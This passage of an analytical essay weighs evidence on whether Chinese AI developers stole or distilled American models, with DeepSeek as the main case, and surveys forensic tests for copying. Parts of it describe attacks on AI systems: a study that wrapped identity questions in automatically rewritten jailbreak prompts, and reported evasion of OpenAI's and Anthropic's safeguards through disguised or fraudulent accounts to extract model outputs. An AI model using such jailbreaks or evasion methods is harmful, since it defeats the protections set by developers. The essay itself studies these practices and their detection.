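Unlike a stolen chip design, stolen weights can be used immediately. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online about a week after the announcement. Within days, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Frontier models need far more hardware than that, but a large Chinese company has it. The thief of a frontier model would also gain any capability that its developer was withholding. Lohn gives the example of Mythos,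 an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company had not released to the public in April 2026, and notes that China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do.

A thief can learn much less from weights about how to make the next model. Weights reveal the architecture but not the discarded experiments, and they don't contain the training data or problem sets in usable form. A country that stole the world's best model would catch up immediately, but could fall behind again as newer models appeared. It could slow that decline by using the stolen model to write code, produce training data and help with research.

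### When companies write their know-how down

In April 2026, Lohn described how experience is being digitized for AI agents. Digitizing it weakens the sceptics' assumption that the most valuable know-how stays in people's heads. Lohn considers such knowledge more helpful to steal than the blueprints China benefited from in the past, because it turns blueprints into working systems.

AI companies seem especially exposed to this because they are among the heaviest users of agents. For example, instructions for an agent that repairs failed training runs might list the common faults, how to recognize them and what to try first. New engineers used to take months to learn this. A thief could give the instructions to its own agent and might not need a person who understood them.

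It is hard to know how far this has gone. Lohn cites no theft of such material, and some judgement may be hard to write down, such as a sense of which research idea deserves a month of computing time. The change can make espionage more productive from now on, but it can't explain much of the progress Chinese companies made before their American competitors began using agents widely.

### Whether theft and innovation reinforce each other

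In both versions of the sceptics' argument, theft cannot make up for a lack of experience. Richard Andres, of the US National War College, takes the contrary view that espionage and innovation reinforce each other. If he is right, engineers who struggle to make a stolen design work learn why it was built that way, which makes them better at their own research and therefore at understanding the next technology their spies steal. Small gains could then accumulate, even if no single theft mattered much.

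The first half of this loop is plausible, because people learn by copying. ITIF gives an example from aviation that involved no theft. China required the aircraft company McDonnell to let Chinese factories build increasingly large parts of the airliners China was buying. As the factories learned to make these parts, Chinese fighters began to appear with better-made fuselages and aluminium skins. The workers gained tacit knowledge by doing the work, probably with McDonnell's help. A thief has the files but nobody to ask, so learning from stolen material is likely to be slower.

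The loop would also work differently in AI than it did in aviation in the 1980s. Chinese AI researchers don't need stolen code to practise, because they can study and modify many open models. If theft feeds innovation in AI, there should be a company whose later research grew out of stolen material. No such company appears in the public cases. Zhisuan, the only Chinese startup linked in those cases to a large collection of stolen AI files, had barely raised its first money when the FBI searched its founder's home.

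## Tests that could tell stolen capability from independent work

Court records contain little evidence that anyone used stolen files, and a rival's finished models rarely show where their methods came from, because a model's weights don't record who devised its training recipe. If one company steals a better way to schedule a training run and another works it out independently, their models may be equally good, with nothing in them to show which company stole the method.

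Tests of a model can sometimes detect copied weights or training on another model's outputs. Detecting a stolen method usually takes evidence from outside the model, such as a company's code and experimental records. A positive result can show at most that a developer used the copied work. It can't show whether a state directed the copying or how many months the copying saved.

### How much an observation should count

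An observation is evidence of theft only if it is more probable when theft happened than when it didn't. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation under theft, divided by its probability under independent work. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds of theft afterwards = odds of theft beforehand × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company stole a competitor's training method, then discovers that the company uses an unusual design the competitor never published. The investigator estimates a 60% chance that the company would use this design if it stole the method and a 30% chance if it worked independently, since good engineers with the same problem often reach the same solution. The likelihood ratio is 2. Among 100 such companies, 12 of the 20 that stole the method would use the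 design, as would 24 of the 80 that worked independently. The discovery therefore raises the probability of theft from 20% to 12 in 36, or 33%.

If the probability of seeing the design were 0.6 under both theft and independent work, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the chance of theft would stay at 20%, however suspicious the design looked. Investigators can't simply multiply the ratios of several observations that have a common cause. A model that calls itself Claude and also writes like Claude may have learned both from the same web pages.

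### Comparing weights

Before training a new model, developers fill it with random numbers, which leave a mark on it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that training did not erase this mark, and that two models' marks stayed different even when the models were trained on the same data in the same order. If a company copies another's weights and trains them further, the resulting model therefore keeps a trace of the original.

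*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units whose order is arbitrary. The twelfth unit of one model should resemble the twelfth unit of an independently trained model only by chance, but it will resemble the twelfth unit of a copy. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matched units fall in the same order. Because the pairing would be random for independent models, the researchers can calculate the probability of a chance match. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models, they correctly identified all 69 that were related. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

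A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns the units before comparing the models. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still identified related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch.

This is the best available test for stolen weights. An American company could run it privately on any model whose weights a Chinese company publishes, but not on a stolen model that the thief keeps on its own servers. The test also can't detect distillation, because a student model starts training from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher.

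Comparing the wrong parameters can cause a false alarm. In January 2026, during a South Korean government contest to build national AI models from scratch, the head of the startup Psionic AI posted an accusation that another startup, Upstage, had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu AI. He had found 96.8% similarity in certain parameters that keep a model's internal values stable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage replied that these parameters look alike in any language model. They also make up only about 0.0004% of Upstage's model, according to Digital Today. The accuser apologized two days later.

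The outcome was different for another contestant, Naver Cloud. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) reports that developers found 99.51% similarity between the vision encoder in Naver's model, the component that processes images, and Alibaba's. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. It had openly reused public weights and described this in its own technical report, but the ministry eliminated the company for it (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). Naver's similarity percentage was close to the first contestant's, but its likelihood ratio was very high, while the first contestant's was near 1.

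Comparing the signals inside running models is a less specific test for copying than comparing their weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 among seven unrelated models, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs of untrained models scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so ordinary training alone makes models more alike.

### Behavioural fingerprints

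When investigators can't get the weights, they can compare behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a simple method in which the tester asks a model many times for a random number between 1 and 100, or for a random letter, and records how often it gives each answer. Models give some answers more often than others, and two services that show the same pattern may be running the same model.

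Such fingerprints are meant mainly to find copied weights, but training on the same text can produce a similar result. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 factual prompts and compared the 20 words that each model ranked as likeliest to come next. Models trained separately on identical data overlapped by 0.48 on average, while fine-tuned models overlapped with their originals by only 0.39. Unrelated models overlapped by 0.22. Correcting for shared vocabulary almost closed the gap between the first two figures, but fine-tuned copies still did not score clearly higher than models trained separately on the same data. *DistDNA* (2026), another fingerprinting paper, warns that a claim of copied weights needs evidence beyond similar responses.

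A company can get stronger evidence by using its own training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether a competitor trained its model independently, but they require this data. Companies may be reluctant to disclose it in a public dispute, though they could still run the tests internally.

### Models that give a rival's name

Users sometimes find that one company's model identifies itself as another's. This is most useful as evidence of distillation, because the answers used to train a model may include the name of the model that produced them. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for this systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a paper for the ACL conference on computational linguistics. Most of the researchers work at Chinese institutions.

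The first measure, identity consistency, used questions such as which company had developed the model. A program wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, and kept rewriting the jailbreaks to make them more effective. Another model checked the answers against the facts. Under the strict score, an answer counted only if the model claimed to be another known model.

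Lee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and four Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Under the strict score, 32% of Qwen-Max's failed answers referred to Claude.

The main source of false positives is AI-written text on the web. People post chatbots' answers online and other companies collect them, so a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never queried ChatGPT. The study's figures are consistent with this problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 0.288 before instruction training, higher than Qwen-Max's 0.25. Instruction training cut Llama's score to 0.082 and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B from 0.211 to zero. Lee and colleagues read the high early scores as a sign of more distillation,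 but web text is at least as good an explanation, because developers usually add a teacher's worked answers later, during post-training. Models also invent false identities, especially when a jailbreak prompt has them play a role.

The test can also miss real distillation. Microsoft relied heavily on GPT's outputs to build Phi-4, yet Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its developer, probably because Microsoft had curated the data about the model's identity.

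The second measure, response similarity, compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4o. A judging model rated how similar they were in style, logic and content on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 scored lowest at 3.63, followed by Doubao at 3.72 and Claude at 3.74. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 scored by an earlier version of GPT-4o. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on one question set rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three.

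However, models can give similar answers without a common source, since correct solutions to the same mathematics problem tend to look alike. On such problems, Gemini scored 4.31 for similarity, the same as the earlier GPT-4o, and Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 4.40. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. Their results better support the weaker claim that many models had absorbed text from GPT or Claude in some way.

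### Writing style

Newer tests look for the teacher model's writing habits in a suspect model's text. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model to imitate GPT, Claude and Gemini in turn, then checked which imitation assigned the highest probability to the suspect's text. The method identified the right family for all six models whose developers had named the teacher, attributing 63% to 94% of each model's texts to that family.

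Ko and colleagues then applied the test to models with no declared teacher. Three Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, most resembled Claude in 85% to 94% of their texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT, but so did four South Korean models and the American model Grok 4.7, which did so in 92% of its texts. Ko and colleagues present these results as resemblance and do not assume distillation. Two comparison models with no reported distillation resembled none of the three families in about 70% of their texts. However, both date from 2024, so the newer models may show more resemblance because their training data contains more AI-written web pages.

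The classifier also makes more mistakes as the companies update their models. Ko and colleagues tested a version covering five model families on releases newer than its training data. It wrongly attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude, so its attributions to Claude deserve particular caution.

Further training does not necessarily remove a teacher model's style. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced words with their parts of speech and counted recurring sequences. They examined twelve public models that other developers had built on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the method identified R1 as the original teacher of all twelve. If the method identifies no teacher, the current text supports no candidate, but distillation may still have happened earlier.

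*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version assigns a much higher probability to one teacher's text, its developer may have trained it on that text. The researchers trained 24 student models and kept the 19 that distillation had improved, and the method identified the teacher of all 19. But for models that outside developers had distilled from R1, accuracy fell to zero when the testers had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. This is a serious limitation, because companies such as OpenAI hide their models' original reasoning.

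A positive result also shows little about how much distillation contributed. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. The direction of influence can also be unclear. When the researchers tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the top-ranked teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and a model from Alibaba. They had no suitable earlier version for comparison and called the result highly uncertain. All three models may carry traces of o1, an older OpenAI model.

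### Planted markers

A company can make copying easier to prove by watermarking its model's answers, which means slightly altering the choice of words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can find. Another model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the pattern. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can weaken or remove it. A watermark also can't help with answers that a competitor collected before the company introduced it. And a competitor's model can pick up the pattern innocently if customers post watermarked answers online.

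Markers planted in internal code can distinguish theft from distillation. For example, a company might add a function that does nothing, or a meaningless constant with many digits. Nobody would independently invent the same one, so finding it in a competitor's code would be very strong evidence of copying. The company must keep the marker out of everything it publishes and have some way to see the competitor's code, such as a leak or a lawsuit. Even then, the marker would not show whether a spy stole the code or an engineer took it to a new job.

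### Development records and unpublished choices

Upstage responded to its accuser within a day by disclosing its training logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. These can show that a company trained its own weights. To show that it also developed its own methods, a company would need older records, including those of failed runs and ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributes). A team that developed a method itself usually has records of earlier, worse versions, which a thief who started with the finished method may lack.

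A missing record of experiments is weak evidence of theft, because a company that took its method from a published paper would not have one either, and some teams keep poor records. A full record doesn't prove independent work, because thieves also need experiments to adapt a stolen method to their own chips and data. Failed attempts dated before the alleged theft are better evidence of independent work, because they are hard to explain if the company stole the idea.

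Investigators can also look for a competitor's unpublished design choices. Arbitrary choices, such as an odd default setting or a shared bug, are much stronger evidence of theft than useful ones, which others may adopt because they work. The main false positives come from common open-source code and engineers who change jobs. Upstage's critics had also pointed to similarities in code, and the company explained that it had used parts of a public codebase under a licence open to anyone.

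### Weighing the four explanations

The table gives rough judgements of how probable each observation is under each explanation. "Published work" includes text on the public web.

| Observation | Theft | Distillation | Published work | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights match those of a secret model | Likely if the thief took weights | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Model gives a rival's name | Possible if the thief took weights | Likely unless developers clean the data | Possible | Unlikely |
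| Writing closely resembles one rival's model | Likely if the thief took weights | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Watermark from a rival's answers | Unlikely | Likely if the student used enough of them | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Marker from a rival's internal code | Likely if the thief reused the code | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Useful unpublished method reappears | Likely if the thief took the method | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
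| Arbitrary unpublished detail reappears | Likely if the thief reused the files | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Failed runs from before the alleged theft | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| No trace of a rival | Likely if the thief took only an idea | Possible | Likely | Likely |

A researcher who learns a secret idea and writes new code for it can produce a model with its own weights, style and record of failed experiments, so the theft may leave no trace in the model. Clean results on all these tests would therefore make stolen weights much less likely but would barely change the probability that an idea was stolen.

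## DeepSeek's 2025 models: theft, distillation or original research

DeepSeek is a useful test case because critics have accused it of several kinds of copying and it has published an unusual amount about how it builds its models. The company, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier, and American share prices fell sharply on the news.

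### The design of V3

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it costs far less to train and run than a model that uses all 671 billion for every token.

DeepSeek changed how the router picks experts in mixture-of-experts models, an existing design. If the router keeps picking the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Engineers usually prevent this by penalizing imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative in which the router adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias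 affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts.

V3's attention design saves memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. V3 instead stores a short compressed vector for each token, along with a small one that records position, and rebuilds the keys and values from them. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

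DeepSeek had already used the attention design and an earlier form of the routing in V2, which it released and described earlier in 2024. This history suggests that DeepSeek developed both designs independently, and no American developer has publicly claimed either design as its own.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It is the most important of these models for the question of copying, because DeepSeek says it gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning, either from people or from other models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company posted in January and later revised, describes the training:

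1. The researchers started with V3-Base, a version of V3 that had been through pre-training but not post-training.
2. They gave it 32 questions at a time and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer.
3. The model produced 16 answers to each question.
4. A program rewarded correct answers. It compared mathematical results with known solutions and ran computer code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.
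5. An algorithm adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely, and the cycle started again. DeepSeek repeated it 10,400 times.

The algorithm in the last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. On harder questions, where fewer answers are correct, each correct answer gets a larger advantage.

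PPO, the usual alternative to GRPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the one being trained, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting the second model, but it does not seem to give the trained model abilities that PPO can't. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

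During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the January version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%. The model's answers also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking, although it had been shown no examples of either.

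R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used it to help train a more readable model, R1. Human annotators and V3 rewrote several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions more clearly, and the researchers fine-tuned V3-Base on them. After a round of reinforcement learning, they collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the resulting model and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. They then fine-tuned V3-Base on this larger set and finished with more reinforcement learning.

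| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), % | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not given |

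DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, explaining that o1 was difficult to use from mainland China. R1's scores do not seem to come mainly from memorized answers. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

### Whether R1-Zero depended on OpenAI's models

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told *Science News* in "A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models" that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models did not improve their AIME scores. R1-Zero's success therefore depended on V3-Base already being good at guessing, and V3-Base may have gained some of that skill from other companies' models.

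DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge this possibility. They write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add answers written by OpenAI's models, but that some of the pages contained many such answers. They also say V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. If that is right, V3-Base could have learned from those pages how earlier OpenAI models answered questions, but not how o1 reasoned.

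The researchers also ran an experiment that relies less on their description of V3's data. They applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 contest, the trained model scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version.

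This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without seeing o1's reasoning. It isn't evidence that R1-Zero learned nothing from OpenAI's models, because Alibaba's model may also have learned from older AI-written text, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. But learning from such text on the public web is neither espionage nor unauthorized distillation.

### What outsiders could check

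Anyone can download V3 and R1, so outsiders can confirm their architecture and test their abilities. They cannot repeat the training exactly, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of DeepSeek's paper, argues that withholding the data makes the work hard to reproduce and falls short of the standards for a major scientific publication.

The training method was easier to check than the data, because other laboratories could try it on their own models. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also reviewed the paper. In an article that Scientific American republished as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he told Nature's news team that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's answers. But he thought replications elsewhere had made it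 fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. The replications show that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying OpenAI's reasoning, but not that it did so.

### What the quoted training cost covered

Many people found DeepSeek's progress suspicious because it seemed so cheap. Early coverage often gave the cost of R1 as about $6 million, but that figure came from the V3 report. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Almost all of that time went to pre-training, which took a cluster of 2,048 chips about 54 days.

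The report states that the cost figure covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Epoch AI found that such experiments use most of AI companies' compute, so the omission is probably large. The figure also estimates what renting the chips would cost, so it doesn't include salaries or what DeepSeek paid to buy chips and build its cluster.

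In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3-Base into R1, including the training of R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Reports that R1 cost $300,000 are therefore misleading if they leave out the cost of V3, which brings the total for the official training runs to about $5.9 million. The table of costs counts only H800 hours and excludes the older A100 chips that the researchers used to try the method on a smaller model.

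Simple arithmetic suggests that the V3 figure is credible for what it covers. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9×10^24 operations with its own formulas, or about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

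Epoch AI estimated R1's total training compute at about 4×10^24 operations and, speculatively, o1's at 4×10^25. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. General algorithmic progress explains only part of the difference. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, four months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a gap of about seven times. That gap is not a measure of copying, because DeepSeek's own engineering also saved compute and the estimate for o1 could be far off, since OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data.

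Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that distillation disclosures show China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. Distillation might explain why V3 was so capable for its size, but it can't explain why its training run cost so little. That cost depends on the amount of compute, which is set by how many active parameters the model has and how many tokens it trains on, wherever those tokens came from.

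### The accusations

In late January 2025, days after R1's release, Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it didn't publish that evidence.

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The committee relied heavily on a statement from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI also said they had used its models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data.

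This is more specific than the January claims, and OpenAI's logs could well support it. But OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee published no logs showing how much data DeepSeek took or which model it went into. A few thousand answers used for comparison would matter much less than a million used for training.

OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and saying it had found new, disguised methods of getting past its defences (Taipei Times 2026, carrying Bloomberg's account). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, stresses that the alleged copying had continued for the past year, while DeepSeek was preparing a major new model. The memo is therefore partly about R1's successors and can't establish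 how DeepSeek made R1. Anthropic published its own accusation, with query counts, the same month.

The US government publicly joined the accusers that September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek among several Chinese companies (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The agencies said the distillation dated back to at least 2024, according to *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If this date applies to DeepSeek, its distillation began early enough to have contributed to V3 or R1.

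### DeepSeek's replies

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during peer review of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in September 2025. The company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature's news team that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

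The denial covers only reasoning examples, and the statement about V3-Base covers only pre-training. Neither directly addresses OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade answers and clean data. The R1 paper names DeepSeek's own V3 as the model that judged answers at several stages. If OpenAI is right, that description is incomplete, but reviewers could not check it against OpenAI's logs.

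Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it also obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under legal agreements. A supplier could have generated part of such a dataset with an American model, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a sincere denial from DeepSeek's researchers would not rule it out.

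The revised paper includes a safety test in which o1 responded to DeepSeek's own set of dangerous questions, a small sign that DeepSeek could get answers from o1 despite the difficulty it described. However, testing a competitor's model is normal and does not show whether DeepSeek trained on o1's answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American agencies in September 2026. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That defense is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the disguised accounts or broken terms of service.

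### Espionage, distillation and chip smuggling

People often conflate three charges against DeepSeek that rest on different evidence. In its report, the House committee accused the company of spying, stealing and evading export controls. The spying charge mainly concerned the collection of American users' data through DeepSeek's app. That would be serious if true, but users' chat records would not have taught DeepSeek how OpenAI trains its models.

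There is no public evidence that DeepSeek built V3 or R1 with secrets from espionage. No prosecutor has charged anyone with passing it an American laboratory's code or weights, and OpenAI's public accusations concern its own models' outputs. DeepSeek's weights are public, so OpenAI could privately compare them with its own. OpenAI would have strong reason to announce a match and has not announced one, so theft of its weights is unlikely.

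Theft of an idea is harder to rule out. Someone inside OpenAI could have told DeepSeek that simple rewards for correct answers were enough to teach a model to reason. But OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek could have learned the general approach without a spy. DeepSeek's researchers also describe two approaches that failed. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other had the model search through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. An insider's tip might have spared them these attempts. Their paper doesn't date the failures, however, so they are only modest evidence of independent work.

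Officials have also accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese state. The United States nearly blacklisted the company for contributing to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). Such ties would not prove that DeepSeek received stolen secrets. At most, they would make it easier for secrets to reach the company if Chinese spies had them.

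The evidence for unauthorized distillation is much stronger. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and three American agencies have accused DeepSeek of it, and the companies can see their own logs. The accusations may not be fully independent, since the agencies could be relying partly on what the companies told them. Even so, people at DeepSeek probably distilled American models at some point. How much this improved V3 and R1 is unknown, and R1-Zero's results suggest that copied reasoning was not essential.

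The chip smuggling allegations concern DeepSeek's hardware. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The House committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips now under export restrictions, but those chips may have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

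V3's final training run needed only 2,048 chips, so it gives no reason to suspect smuggling. Smuggled chips might have helped with earlier experiments. If so, DeepSeek would have had more compute for its own research, but its methods would be no less original.

### Whether V4 fits a copying account

If DeepSeek relied on copying, it should do well where American models already give good answers and contribute little of its own to how models work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next major model, fits the second prediction poorly. In its subtitle, DeepSeek promises highly efficient handling of a million tokens of text at once. Google's Gemini had already shown that models could handle that much text, but a competitor's answers don't reveal how to do it efficiently. That depends on architecture and engineering, which DeepSeek must have developed itself, taken from published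 work or stolen in some other way. Its earlier work on compressing attention makes in-house development the most natural explanation.

V4-Pro also beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing reports in Chinese, winning 66% of 527 contests and losing 31%. This is weaker evidence of original research than the architecture, because DeepSeek ran the comparison itself and a Chinese company has advantages in Chinese writing. A student model can also surpass its teacher at one task after learning from it at others.

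Distillation could still have helped in V4's post-training. In its memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to extract answers while preparing its next model. Ko and colleagues found that V4-Pro's writing resembles GPT's, but this adds little evidence because several other companies' models shared the resemblance. DeepSeek could have designed an original architecture and then filled gaps in its training data with a competitor's answers, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

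If American companies block distillation, DeepSeek's next releases should give a better idea of how much it depended on the practice. DeepSeek should begin to fall further behind within a generation or two if it relied mainly on copied answers, but keep roughly the same distance if it relied on its own research. However, the United States is also tightening chip controls, which could slow Chinese developers too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If DeepSeek also slows down, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of distillation or a shortage of chips.

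## Records of Chinese firms' distillation of American models

American AI companies have the best records of distillation because their logs show the queries each account sends to their models. Outsiders can't inspect these logs. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China.

### Anthropic's counts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had disguised where the requests came from. According to Euronext, Anthropic told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports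 that Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million (June) | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million (February); over 23 million (September) | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million (February) | Coding, tool use |
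| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 (February) | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |

The abilities listed for Moonshot come from the February disclosure. Moonshot's two figures should not be added together, because Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and may include some exchanges already counted in February.

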